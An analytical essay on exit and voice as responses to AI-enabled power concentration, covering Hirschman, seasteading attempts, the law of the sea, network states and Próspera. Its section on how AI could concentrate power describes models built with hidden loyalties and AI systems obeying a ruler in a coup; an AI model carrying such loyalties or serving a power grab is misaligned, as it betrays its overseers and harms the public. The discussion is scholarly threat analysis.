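# Seasteading and exit as a response to AI-enabled power concentration

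## Exit, voice and power concentrated through AI

In political theory, exit means leaving an organisation or a state, or moving one's money or business out of it. Voice means trying to change the organisation or state from within, by complaint, protest or vote. Most political thought concerns voice, but a smaller tradition favours exit. Two recent plans in that tradition are the seastead, a permanent settlement at sea with some political autonomy, and the network state, an online community that acquires land and seeks diplomatic recognition. Advanced AI would be a hard test for exit, because if a few people came to hold great power through AI, others might not be able to protect themselves by leaving.

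Leaving can protect the people who leave. It can also help those who stay, if the ruler behaves better for fear of losing more people or money. The economist Albert O. Hirschman studied when exit restrains the powerful and when it relieves the pressure on them.

### Two responses to decline

Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) starts with an organisation that is getting worse, such as a firm whose goods have become shoddier or a school that teaches badly. Its customers or members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit is simple and needs no one else's help, but managers have to guess what went wrong. Complaining lets managers know, but it takes time and effort and usually works only if others join in.

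Hirschman argued that exit can weaken voice by drawing away the people most likely to complain. His example was the Nigerian railways of the 1960s, which stayed bad even though lorries competed hard with them. The lorries even carried peanuts grown some 800 miles from the ports, a cargo that ought to have suited rail. Hirschman's explanation was that the shippers who cared most about good service, and would otherwise have made the most trouble for the management, had moved to the lorries. Losing their money put little pressure on the railways because the public treasury covered the deficit. Without the lorries, angry customers might have forced a reform. He saw the same pattern in American public schools, which lose the parents most likely to fight for improvement when those who care most about education move their children to private schools.

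Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, is an attachment that delays exit. A loyal member stays longer than her immediate interest would suggest and tries to fix problems in the meantime. She can still threaten to leave, which gives her complaints their force. Hirschman thought Americans had always been quicker to leave than to argue, from the pilgrims and the pioneers to the hippies of his own day, who withdrew to set up a separate "scene".

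Hirschman himself emigrated from Germany after Hitler took power. *Can the refugee speak?* (Heins, 2020) quotes a passage in which he suggested that *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* might have originated in repressed guilt at having left a weakened Jewish community behind. He also thought the guilt made no sense, since by then nobody had any practical chance of effective voice, whether they stayed or left. Exit of that kind saves the person who leaves but has no effect on the ruler.

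### When people and money leave a state

The 1970 book dealt only briefly with states. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) discusses them at length, starting with stateless societies. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss reported in 1944 that among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who found a chief too demanding left and joined another band. This kept any chief from gathering much power. But Hirschman added that such peoples could not withstand centralised societies that did not let their members leave. Easy exit can keep a community free internally while leaving it weak against a strong neighbour. This should worry any small settlement that hopes to stay out of a contest between great powers.

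In eighteenth-century Europe, wealth began to move across borders. A king can always find land and tax it, but Montesquieu noticed that the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that a merchant could use abroad, let traders send their wealth anywhere without leaving a trace. Sudden seizures became unprofitable, and rulers had to govern more wisely than they might have intended. Adam Smith similarly argued that an owner of capital who faced a burdensome tax, or too much prying into his affairs, would move his capital to another country, along with the industry it supported.

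Hirschman was less optimistic about the mobility of capital than Smith or Montesquieu. He argued that by the 1970s owners of capital often fled from taxes on the privileges of the rich and from social reform, so the mobility that had once checked despots now helped the wealthy block change. He noticed an exception in the largest and most powerful countries, where owners felt they had nowhere else to go. They tried to influence public opinion and policy at home, and made some concessions when reform was plainly necessary.

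The emigration of people also had mixed effects. It removed dissenters who might have organised opposition at home. Hirschman cited a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War, in which the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. He also conjectured that European governments found it safer to widen the suffrage once many of their discontented subjects had left. If he was right, a government does not always suffer when people leave.

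Sometimes, though, departures threaten the state itself, which gives its rulers a reason to act, whether by encouraging people to stay or by preventing them from leaving. Ireland lost about 15 of every thousand residents each year between 1956 and 1961, and in 1958 its parties accepted a national economic plan meant to give people a reason to stay. Emigration later fell, though Hirschman left open how much of the fall was due to the plan and how much to Britain's economic troubles. East Germany, which was losing citizens to West Germany in the same years, built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop them from leaving.

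The fall of the Berlin Wall after 28 years made Hirschman revise his theory. He had treated exit and voice mainly as rivals, because the more people leave, the fewer remain to protest. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), he concluded that mass flight and mass demonstrations had together brought down the regime. Some marchers chanted "we want out" and others "we're staying here", which activists later told him could also mean "you won't get rid of us". His account of Dresden, quoted in *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism*, describes a crowd that went in five days from desperately trying to leave the country to choosing representatives to speak for it. In Leipzig, people demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row, as Lohmann records, and turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Wall fell.

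Exit helped voice in East Germany in 1989, but that does not prove it generally does. For years beforehand, the government had used exit against its opponents. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, a study of more than 500 randomly selected East German emigration files, found that officials were significantly more likely to let applicants go if they had engaged in active opposition. A regime that chooses who leaves can remove its opponents a few at a time. In 1989 the East German government lost control of how many people left. East Germans also had an unusual advantage because neighboring West Germany was richer and freer, shared their language and treated them as citizens.

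### What exit needs in order to restrain a ruler

Economists had a much simpler picture of exit. Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) addresses an old problem with public services: if people expect to be charged according to how much they value a park or a police force, they have a reason to understate that value. Tiebout's answer was to let them move. If many towns offer different mixes of taxes and services, households show what they want by choosing where to live, much as shoppers do by choosing what to buy.

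The result rests on strong assumptions. People have many towns to choose from, know what each one offers, and move freely to the one that suits them best. Everyone lives on dividends, so no one has to stay near a job. One town's services neither help nor harm its neighbours. Each town has an ideal size, set by something fixed such as its land, and tries to attract newcomers only when it is below that size.

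Real suburbs fall well short of Tiebout's model. Hirschman complained that income and wealth determine who can vote with their feet, and that in the United States, where racial discrimination made this inequality worse, it produced ghettos and half-ruined cities. Tiebout also assumed that other places exist and that communities want residents, the two things most in doubt for anyone facing a powerful ruler.

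In Hirschman's cases, exit can restrain a ruler only if people have somewhere to go and their departure harms the ruler. The Nigerian shippers had somewhere to go, but the railway's managers didn't need their business. In Montesquieu's Europe, both conditions held, because merchants could move their wealth abroad and kings needed it.

Clark, Golder and Golder, in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, recast Hirschman's scheme as a model of power, in which people try either to influence others or to escape their influence. In a simple game of this kind, a state has taken something worth 1 from a citizen. She can leave, which is worth *E* to her, or stay and keep quiet, which is worth 0. She can also protest, which lowers her payoff by *c*. If she stays, the state gains *L*.

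Suppose she protests. If the state gives back what it took, it ends up with *L* and she ends up with 1 − *c*. If it ignores her, she leaves only if *E* > 0, and the state then keeps the 1 but loses *L*. If *E* < 0, she stays and the state has both, 1 + *L*. So the state gives way only when *E* > 0 and *L* > 1, meaning that she would be better off leaving than putting up with the loss, and her presence is worth more to the state than what it took. Even then, she protests only if 1 − *c* > *E*; otherwise she simply leaves. When *E* > 0 but *L* < 1, she leaves without protesting because the state would ignore her. When *E* < 0, she stays and says nothing.

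Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* describes a bargain between an organisation's leaders and its members. The leaders can prevent a costly exit by changing their policy, and members who have a say in that policy get a share of what everyone gains when they stay. If the leaders lose nothing when members leave, there is nothing to bargain over. A ruler can also lower *E* with a wall or with influence over the places people might flee to.

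### How AI could concentrate power

AI-enabled power concentration means a small group gaining lasting control over others because AI does work that once needed many people's cooperation. Most of the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Using AGI on a large scale requires compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI.

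In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, explained how AI could concentrate power. Today anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a company the size of Amazon needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. With enough compute, a small group could copy AI workers instead, so people's refusal would no longer matter. Money would also turn into labour far faster, because copying software is quicker than hiring and coordinating people. Hadshar's fear depends on AI continuing to improve. If it had stopped at the level of late 2025, she said, she would have expected some concentration of power, but within the range already seen in history.

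The most direct route is a seizure of power. The head of an AI company might build hidden loyalties into models that a government then adopts. A head of state might fill the armed forces with AI systems loyal to him personally, and then cancel elections. Coups and crackdowns have often failed because soldiers or officials would not carry them out. The Leipzig marches, for example, ended without a massacre partly because armed men held back. Replacing soldiers with obedient AI systems would remove that safeguard.

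A company or state might also gain such a large lead in AI that it wouldn't need a coup to take power. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that AI services can reach customers anywhere, so a few firms in the United States and China could control a large part of the world's cognitive labour. In his scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of their rivals exempt these firms from ordinary rules. The firms absorb industries such as energy and logistics and merge into the security state. They could then punish a country by cutting off its access to AI services, which would disrupt it much as a national strike would.

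As Carvalho notes, how likely this is depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make catching up easier, though running them at scale still takes compute. A lead can matter well before AGI. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic declined to release its most capable model and offered it to some 50 vetted partners instead. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) allows that this may have been the responsible course, but objects that a private firm made the decision alone.

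The slowest route to concentrated power does not require a malicious actor. Most people have influence over those in power through their work, because they pay taxes out of wages and can strike. If AI did the work, Hadshar argues, governments could draw their revenue from the AI industry and neglect their citizens, as the rulers of some oil states have. In the scenario she imagines, countries like the United States keep the vote, but party insiders choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. The candidates compete to offer better handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. People also depend on AI to sort through more information than they could read, which makes it harder for them to notice what is happening. Carvalho goes further, arguing that once the owners of capital no longer need workers, they lose their reason to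 support public education or a basic income. He calls this a tail risk, a catastrophic outcome worth studying even if it is unlikely.

One objection is that almost everyone would lose from such concentrated power, including many people who are now rich and influential, so they would have reason to prevent it. Hadshar answers that events may move too fast for institutions to respond, that wars or unemployment may distract people, and that high returns on capital may buy off the part of the elite best able to resist. These answers are plausible, but they do not apply equally to every route to concentrated power. Speed helps a coup, whereas a slow loss of influence leaves years in which people still have votes and jobs to bargain with, so they would have to be deceived or bought off for a long time.

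Stanger thinks some of the loss has already happened. She writes that people who live inside the AI companies' systems have "no exit and no voice". That is too strong a description of 2026, since customers can cancel one service and subscribe to another. But they cannot take with them the conversations and corrections that made the old service useful. Stanger wants them to have a right to move this data to a competitor, as people move a phone number between carriers. Such a right would give customers some leverage over a firm as long as there are good competitors and the firm wants their business. It would give them very little leverage over a company that had pulled far ahead of the rest.

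## Seasteading: the theory, the law of the sea and the attempts

Patri Friedman, a former Google engineer and a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, wants citizens to be able to switch governments much as customers switch firms. Since 2002 he has argued that settling the sea is the way to make this possible.

### Government as an industry

Friedman made his best-known case in *Beyond Folk Activism* (2009), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. He was writing to fellow libertarians, who want a much smaller state. He thought they were wasting their time on debates, policy papers and election campaigns. Humans, he argued, evolved in small bands, where anyone who disliked how the band shared its meat could win over a few dozen others. Modern activists follow the same instinct in countries of millions, where he thought it fails. Politicians respond to incentives, he wrote, so campaigning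 against a bad policy is like complaining about a price while ignoring supply and demand.

Reforming the constitution would change the incentives, but the politicians who benefit from the present rules would have to agree to it. Friedman and the political scientist Brad Taylor call this a catch-22 in *Seasteading* (2012). Many economists want governments to compete for residents, for example by giving more power to towns or special zones, but the rules would have to change before competition could improve them. Friedman and Taylor conclude that such reforms are likely only where nobody needs them.

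That is too simple, since Friedman and Taylor themselves accept that rulers give up power when circumstances force them to. The legal scholar Ilya Somin also pointed out that Milton Friedman's advocacy had helped end the American military draft. In a reply, *Seasteading and Its Critics* (2009), Patri Friedman admitted he had gone too far in calling advocacy useless, though he still thought technology was a more realistic way to change the world.

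Friedman instead treats government as an industry in which countries sell services to citizens. The industry is very uncompetitive. It has a high barrier to entry, because states already own all the land and anyone who wants to start a new government must first win a war, an election or a revolution. Switching countries is also hard, because an emigrant needs another country's permission to enter and usually leaves behind a home, a job and friends. Friedman thinks governments exploit their citizens for the same reason that monopolies exploit their customers.

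A new technology can lower the barrier to entry without any government's consent. A floating platform is expensive, but much cheaper than a war. Friedman and Taylor expected space on early seasteads to cost about as much as space in a major American city, and to get cheaper as seasteads grew. People could then try many small societies, libertarian or otherwise, and see which attracted residents.

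### Homes that can move

Another advantage of the sea over land is that heavy things are cheap to move on water. Friedman's first written version of the theory, *Dynamic Geography* (2002), proposed floating homes and buildings that their owners could move from one government to another. His father, the economist David Friedman, had once imagined a world in which everyone lives in a trailer. In the story, as retold in Reason's *Homesteading on the High Seas*, the president of France announces new taxes and conscription, and wakes the next morning to find that almost the whole population has driven away.

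Dynamic geography would also answer an objection to Tiebout's model of people choosing among towns. The economist Bryan Caplan had pointed out that bad government lowers the price of land. Suppose a town permanently adds $1,000 a year to the tax on a house. At an interest rate of 5 percent, buyers will pay about $20,000 less for the house, so the owner loses as much by selling as by staying. The owner of a floating house could tow it somewhere with lower taxes. If towing costs $5,000, the tax cannot cost her much more than that.

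Friedman and Taylor hope that bad governments would also end more peacefully at sea. On land, it often takes a war or a revolution to break the hold of entrenched interest groups, whereas the residents of a seastead could gradually float away.

They admit that jobs and social ties hold people in place far more than the cost of moving, so being able to move one's house would have only a minor effect. They expect mobile businesses to have a larger effect because, they argue, a government that improves its services to keep the few firms that are ready to leave will improve them for everyone else too. But governments can also offer a mobile firm a special tax deal without changing anyone else's taxes.

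Their best historical example is the Bajau Laut, a people of Southeast Asia who lived entirely on boats until the 1950s. Between five and fifty families moored together, and an unhappy group could leave for another mooring. Each community traded with a lord on the coast in return for protection from slave raiders. If he treated them badly, they could find another lord further along the coast. The Bajau Laut got decent terms this way, even though people on land looked down on them, because the lords wanted their trade and no single lord controlled the whole coast.

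### The Seasteading Institute and Thiel's essay

In 2008 Friedman and the engineer Wayne Gramlich founded the Seasteading Institute, a non-profit, with $500,000 from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook. Opinio Juris' *Seasteading* (2008) cites a plan to put a prototype in San Francisco Bay within two years, but this did not happen. Friedman also wanted to hold a floating festival, a week's holiday at sea that might grow into a permanent settlement.

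Thiel explained his own reasons in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), also written for Cato Unbound. "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," he wrote. He thought voters would not choose free markets, and he partly blamed the growth of welfare and women's votes. After an outcry, he added that he did not want to take away anyone's vote. He wanted libertarians to use technology to escape politics instead of trying to win at it.

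He named cyberspace, outer space and the sea as places to escape to. Online worlds already existed, but he feared that escaping into them might be more imaginary than real. Space offered unlimited room, but he did not expect people to settle it before the second half of the century. He considered the technology for settling the sea less certain than the internet but far more realistic than space travel.

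Thiel and Friedman supported the same project, but Thiel mainly wanted a refuge, while Friedman also wanted to pressure governments on land. That pressure would work only if a great many people and businesses could leave.

### The law by distance from shore

In 1982 states adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which divides the sea into zones measured in nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). The United States never joined the convention but accepts most of these rules as customary law. A seastead's legal position depends on its distance from the coast and on whether it counts as a ship or an artificial island.

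| Distance from shore | Zone | Foreign ship | Artificial island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 nautical miles | Territorial sea | May pass through peacefully, but the coastal state is sovereign | Needs the coastal state's consent |
| 12 to 200 nautical miles | Exclusive economic zone | Sails freely under the law of its flag state, but needs permission to fish or drill | Needs the coastal state's consent and comes under its law, including tax and immigration law |
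| Beyond 200 nautical miles | High seas | Sails under the law of its flag state | Any state may build one, but no state may claim the sea around it |

Between 12 and 24 miles, the coastal state may also stop ships to enforce its customs, tax, immigration and health laws. In some places its rights over the seabed extend beyond 200 miles.

The convention does not define "ship" or "artificial island", so it is unclear which a seastead would be. A floating hotel that sails from place to place is clearly a ship. A home that stays in one spot for years looks more like an artificial island, and within 200 miles of land it would then need permission from the government its owners might want to avoid. Moving around would therefore help a seastead legally, but its residents and businesses would probably prefer it to stay in one place.

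No state can claim sovereignty over any part of the high seas, and an artificial island has no territorial sea of its own. Somin warned that governments or the United Nations could use the law of the sea treaty to justify suppressing a libertarian state there. A seastead also needs a flag, because without one it would have no state to protect it, and any country's warship may board a ship that has no nationality. Piracy means violence or robbery, so Friedman was not quite right when he told Becker in *Building Atlantis*, a 2026 interview, that such a ship counts as a pirate.

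### Starting under a friendly flag

Friedman's answer is for a seastead to begin by flying an existing country's flag. A ship's owners can register it with almost any willing country, and many choose Panama or Liberia, which impose few requirements. Friedman told Becker that these countries in effect franchise their sovereignty. Owners who dislike one flag state's rules can switch to another, so the flag system is already close to the market in government that Friedman wants. Opinio Juris objects that flying another country's flag undercuts a seastead's claim to sovereignty.

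Friedman and Taylor wanted autonomy in practice before sovereignty, and thought a seat at the United Nations was a long way off. *Charting the Course*, a strategy paper Mutabdzija and Borders wrote for the Institute in about 2011, gives one reason for waiting: existing countries decide which new countries to recognise. Mutabdzija and Borders proposed to work within current law and hoped to settle thousands of people at sea within ten years.

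Critics asked why powerful states would allow even this much. Friedman replied in 2009 that the United States intervenes all over the world, but only against a short list of offences, such as research on weapons of mass destruction, harbouring terrorists, anonymous banking and exporting drugs. He argued that a seastead that banned these could be free in most other ways. He added that if states would not tolerate freedom on the high seas, they would not tolerate it anywhere.

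States have also acted against offshore gambling and broadcasting. Before the Second World War, casino ships anchored just outside American waters, and the government exceeded its territorial limits to shut some of them down. In the 1960s, pirate radio stations broadcast to Europe from ships. Friedman and Taylor describe how Britain dealt them a devastating blow, without boarding any ships, by making it illegal for British businesses to advertise on them. The stations did help persuade European governments to liberalise broadcasting, so exit put some pressure on rulers. But governments also wrote a rule against unauthorised broadcasting from the high seas into the 1982 convention. If states will act against gambling and radio, they may well act against untested medical treatments, one of the businesses Friedman and Taylor recommend.

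A foreign flag may not exempt a seastead from American law either. According to the Seasteading Institute's summary of research the lawyer Shane Balloun did for it, the United States can interfere with suspicious vessels even beyond 200 miles, and a seastead's best protection is a close relationship with its flag state. Another Institute summary warns that American owners can lose the benefit of a foreign flag if a court decides they chose it to escape their obligations under American law. In January 2021, in *How Seasteading Frees the World in 2021*, the Institute was still asking donors for money to obtain a flag for seasteads.

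### Three attempts

The Institute's plans moved closer to land over time. In 2013 the Dutch firm DeltaSync designed platforms for 20 to 30 people that would cost about $15 million, or at least $500,000 per resident. The historian Raymond Craib writes on the PM Press blog (2021) that the Institute scaled back its plans because it needed cheap labour and links to cities, and because the law was uncertain.

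The Seasteading Institute found a possible host in French Polynesia, a self-governing French territory in the South Pacific. In January 2017 the Institute and the territory's government signed a memorandum of understanding, under which the Institute would study the economic and environmental effects and the government would consider special rules for the site. Joe Quirk and others from the Institute set up a company, Blue Frontiers, to build about a dozen structures in a sheltered lagoon by 2020, at a cost of around $60 million. The islands would have been in territorial waters, with special rules but not sovereignty. Many residents objected that rich foreigners would use their lagoon to avoid tax. With elections due in spring 2018, the government announced that the memorandum had lapsed at the end of 2017 and did not bind it. Blue Frontiers never built an island.

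The second attempt was far smaller, and its builders did not ask the coastal state for permission. In early 2019 a group called Ocean Builders put a two-storey cabin, about six metres wide, on a floating pillar off Phuket, Thailand, for roughly $150,000. Chad Elwartowski, an American who had made money in bitcoin, lived there with his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet. The builders believed the cabin was just over 12 nautical miles from land and therefore in international waters.

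In April the Thai navy accused the couple of threatening Thailand's sovereignty, a crime punishable by death. They had already fled when the navy came to take the cabin apart and tow it ashore. Even if the builders had measured the distance correctly, the cabin was well inside Thailand's exclusive economic zone, where nobody may build an artificial island without Thai consent. Thailand therefore had a good legal reason to remove the cabin, though calling something so small a threat to the nation seems excessive.

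Ocean Builders next tried a ship. The pandemic had made cruise ships cheap, and in autumn 2020 the group bought the *Pacific Dawn*, a 245-metre liner, for about $9.5 million. They renamed it *Satoshi* after the unknown inventor of bitcoin and planned to moor it off Panama as a floating community for cryptocurrency workers. This time they had a friendly government and a ship that had carried passengers for decades, but they could not get insurance for its new role and gave up in December, before any paying residents had moved in. Ambassador Cruise Line, a British company, acquired the ship in 2021 and returned it to ordinary cruising.

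### Palmer Luckey's SLAB

A much richer project became public on 17 November 2026, when Palmer Luckey announced on X that he had been developing a seastead called SLAB. Luckey sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook in 2014 and later co-founded the weapons company Anduril. Fox and Lion's *Palmer Luckey reveals SLAB seastead for U.S. industry* (2026) quotes him as saying it is designed to last 1,000 years. He said that he and a few close friends had invested in 2017 at a valuation of $1 billion, which is the value they placed on the whole project, not the amount they put in. He acknowledged that SLAB still had a long way to go.

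Luckey wants SLAB to be cheaper than land and free of the state and local laws that, he says, cripple American industries such as metal processing, oil refining and medical research. He was annoyed that journalists were about to call it a floating AI data centre. In the passages that either outlet quotes, he did not claim sovereignty or any exemption from federal law, although TechSpot's *Palmer Luckey plans to build a sovereign city at sea* (2026) says in its headline that the city would be free from US laws. He called SLAB a relief valve for "outdated rules and regulations" but did not say whose. Some may be federal, since a federal agency decides which new drugs Americans can buy.

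Avoiding only state and local law is a more modest goal, and American law allows some of it. Under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, federal law covers artificial islands on the American continental shelf, and the neighbouring state's laws apply there only where they do not conflict with it. *Offshore wind and state laws* (Martin, 2019) describes a Supreme Court case that narrowed the states' role further. Brian Newton worked on oil rigs off California, spending 12 hours a day on duty and 12 on standby. California law would have entitled him to pay for the standby hours, but federal law did not. The court sided with his employer, holding that state law applies offshore only where federal law leaves a gap. If SLAB stood on the American shelf, its owners could escape many state rules but not federal ones.

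### Cost, distance and consent

In 2026, Friedman told Becker that cost had been the main obstacle to seasteading, and that he did not think there were really any legal ones. He gave the example of *The World*, a cruise ship whose residents own their apartments. The cheapest apartment had cost about $50,000 a year to run, roughly a sixth of its purchase price. At a discount rate of 5 percent, paying that every year forever is equivalent to paying $1 million today, more than three times the price of the apartment. A new settlement must also attract its first residents before it has the jobs and services that draw people to a city. Friedman now works on new cities on land.

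Engineering mattered mostly because of its cost. Cruise ships and oil platforms show that people can live at sea, as Friedman often says. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *I'm Not Seaing It* that trucks and trailer parks also show that people can live on wheels, yet nobody concludes that trailer parks will transform government. Thiel, who gave the project about $1.7 million in all, had decided by 2017 that it was not quite feasible.

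Friedman is probably right that cost kept people off the high seas, but he understates the role of law. French Polynesia's government let its agreement lapse and Thailand's navy removed the cabin, while *Satoshi* failed because private insurers would not cover it. The cost of living far out pushed seasteaders towards the coast, where they needed a government's consent. *Atlas Swam* (2012), by the geographer Philip Steinberg and two colleagues, made a similar prediction, that seasteaders would unwittingly reinforce the structures they meant to escape. SLAB may have better luck with its neighbours because Luckey presents it as a way to strengthen the United States, but for the same reason it would be a poor refuge from the American government.

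## The network state and the idea of an AI for every community

Balaji Srinivasan, an American investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wants people to form a community online before they look for a physical location. He set out an early version of the idea in "Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit", a talk he gave to start-up founders in October 2013. Borrowing Hirschman's terms, he compared the United States to an ageing software company whose discontented employees could try to reform it or leave and start a rival. He wanted technologists to build a society that people would choose to join, ultimately outside the United States. People could make part of this exit without moving, for example by using Bitcoin to avoid state-run money.

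### From online community to recognised state

Srinivasan turned the talk into a plan in the chapter *On Network States* of *The Network State* (2022). He defines a network state by about a dozen features. Its members share a moral idea that the rest of the world rejects, accept a founder as their leader, use a common cryptocurrency and own property in many places. The state also has enough people, income and land to win diplomatic recognition from an existing government.

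Srinivasan proposes that a community work up to government recognition in stages. A founder first gathers a "startup society" online. It becomes a "network union" once members can act together, and a "network archipelago" once they have jointly paid for homes, offices and shops around the world. In one of his examples, members of a society that bans sugar might start with apartment buildings and gyms, and later buy small towns. To impress governments, a society would publish a running census on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can easily alter. Srinivasan imagines a society proving that it has 10,000 residents and a combined income of $1 billion a year. If a government then recognises the society, it becomes a network state.

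Seasteaders look for a place outside existing states and hope that people will come, whereas Srinivasan would gather the people first and have them buy ordinary buildings, which is far cheaper than building at sea. Those buildings would still be subject to the law of the country they are in. Srinivasan accepts this for the early stages and would leave crime to the local police. Diplomatic recognition would not necessarily solve the problem, because one government's recognition does not bind the others on whose land members live.

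### The Network School in Malaysia

In 2024 Srinivasan opened the Network School in Forest City, a large and mostly empty development in the Malaysian state of Johor. Technology workers and entrepreneurs lived and studied there together. The school was a company with a business licence from the city council and had no legal autonomy. Its foreign residents needed the same papers as other visitors.

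In July 2026, social media users alleged that Israelis had joined the school by entering Malaysia on other countries' passports. Malaysia has no diplomatic relations with Israel and generally bars holders of Israeli passports. Some people also saw Srinivasan's book as a threat to Malaysian sovereignty. Srinivasan criticised the accusations and halted a 500 million ringgit expansion (Mustaffa 2026, *Network School*).

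Immigration officers inspected the school and found that its members had valid travel documents. According to Malaysiakini's Tamil edition (2026), officials questioned 379 foreigners in two rounds and found no evidence of illegal activity, though they could not locate 19 of the 430 people linked to the school. The city council revoked the licence anyway, and its officers sealed the premises on 22 July. *Malaysia's Network School premises closed, signboards taken down and covered* (Devi, 2026) reports that the council cited breaches of the licence conditions and of the building's approved use. AsiaOne's *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (2026) quotes Johor's chief minister making a broader point, that no company may stand above "the sovereignty of the country's laws".

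The breaches may have been real, but the timing suggests the council acted because of the public anger. It needed only a local by-law to close the network state movement's most prominent project.

Within days, Srinivasan had a new host in Kazakhstan (Ang, 2026, *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron*). *Qué pinta Farcaster en el proyecto de Balaji en Kazajistán* (Fernandez, 2026) described a plan there in October for communities with housing, training and jobs. An online community can survive the loss of its building, which is an advantage over a seastead. But it still needs a host, and Kazakhstan's government is more authoritarian than Malaysia's.

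### Próspera in Honduras

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, has had far more autonomy. In 2013 Honduras passed a law that let special zones set their own taxes and business regulations and run their own civil courts, while national criminal law still applied. An American company runs Próspera, and its backers include Pronomos Capital, a fund that Patri Friedman started with money from Thiel.

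Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, describes a visit to Próspera in *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025). About 100 people lived there, and the place where he stayed had one restaurant and nothing else within walking distance. Próspera's founders wanted to replace many regulations with insurance. A business could do as it liked if an insurer agreed to compensate anyone it harmed, which would give the insurer a reason to insist on safety. So far the only insurer belongs to the zone, so nobody has tested whether competing insurers would regulate businesses well. Próspera gives 12 percent of its tax revenue to Honduras.

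Many Hondurans saw the zones as a surrender of national territory. A new government had promised to abolish them, and in April 2022 Congress unanimously repealed the law that allowed them. The company behind Próspera filed a claim for about $10.7 billion under a trade agreement between the United States and Central America, arguing that Honduras had guaranteed the zone's legal stability for decades. The claim amounts to more than $100 million for each person living in Próspera when Buterin visited. The case is before ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states.

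In September 2024 the Supreme Court went further than Congress and ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. Honduras had also withdrawn from ICSID that year. The withdrawal did not end a case already under way, and Honduras rejoined on 16 August 2026, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026). El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) reports that Próspera was still expanding on Roatán in June 2026, but the zones "remain legally void", according to Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026).

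Próspera thus keeps some autonomy in practice after losing its basis in Honduran law. Congress and the Supreme Court were able to withdraw that basis, but doing so may cost the country a great deal of money. The Network School had no such protection. An arbitration award would compensate Próspera's investors but not restore their right to govern. The case also shows that exit can conflict with other people's voice, since Hondurans voted for a government that opposed the zones.

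### What became of Zuzalu

In 2023 Buterin had run his own experiment, Zuzalu, which brought about 200 people to Montenegro for two months, including Ethereum developers, AI researchers and people who hoped to slow ageing. He judged it a success as a community, and it inspired many similar gatherings. But he noticed that two early ambitions, legal autonomy and new forms of government, tended to fade. People who stay somewhere for a month have little use for their own laws, and they don't need elections because anyone unhappy with the organisers can start a rival gathering. One successor, Vitalia, has already split in two.

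These gatherings come close to the free exit that Friedman imagined at sea, because members have so little at stake that they can easily leave. Buterin feared the gatherings would turn into ordinary conferences, and he now wants permanent centres. A centre would not have to be large, since Longyearbyen, a town of 2,600 people in the Norwegian Arctic, supports a school, a hospital and an airport.

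Buterin expects zones inside existing countries to be a better route to legal autonomy than new countries, because governments hate to give up sovereignty over even small areas. He thinks a government should not be able to abolish a zone whenever the political mood changes. But it could have some influence, for instance by adjusting the zone's privileges by a limited amount. Honduras had no such option, so its politicians had to choose between tolerating Próspera and repealing the whole law.

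### The founder's power over those who join

A network state would also have its own government, and its members might need protection from it. They join by signing what Srinivasan calls a social smart contract, which gives an administrator limited control over their digital accounts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. Members might also have to put down a deposit. If a member misbehaved, a digital trial could end with her deposit frozen and the society's electronic locks closed to her.

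Siddarth, Weyl and Slaughter argue in *We need network societies, not network states* that exit is asymmetric in Srinivasan's proposal. He insists that people may always leave an existing country, but he would let founders hold the property of those who want to leave a network state. A founder could use that power to make leaving so costly that members put up with bad treatment.

Srinivasan replies that governments already freeze people's money, as Canada did during the truckers' protests of 2022. He adds that members of a network state would have agreed to the terms in advance, could choose among many societies, and could limit what they put at risk, as people do when they deposit money with a cryptocurrency exchange, and that anyone could leave at any time to found a new society.

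The comparison with an exchange looked worse after the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a few months after the book appeared. FTX's customers had also signed up voluntarily and had plenty of other exchanges to choose from, but they could not withdraw their money. Choice protects people before they hand over their assets, and afterwards only if they can get the assets back. A smart contract could guarantee withdrawals that no founder can block, but Srinivasan compares joining to using a contract whose administrators keep special keys. He also asks what should happen if a member withdraws her consent just before a punishment, but does not answer.

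Srinivasan writes that Ford's customers do not need a say in how Ford is run because they can buy another car. He concedes that Google is harder to avoid, so people might want "some kind of say" in what happens there, but he treats this case as an exception. Being hard to avoid would be normal for a company or state with a commanding lead in AI, so by his own reasoning people would need a voice in how it is run.

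### Who gets to leave

Siddarth and her colleagues also doubt that many people could use a network state. They estimate that "at most 1%" of the world's population could, after excluding religious believers, people attached to a place, family or nation, people committed to democracy or equality, and anyone who cannot afford property. This guess is probably too low, because Srinivasan names a return to traditional religion as a possible founding idea, and believers have often moved together to start communities. But they are right to exclude people who cannot afford property. They fear an archipelago of gated communities for the wealthy while public services elsewhere decay, which is Hirschman's worry that the members who care most will leave first.

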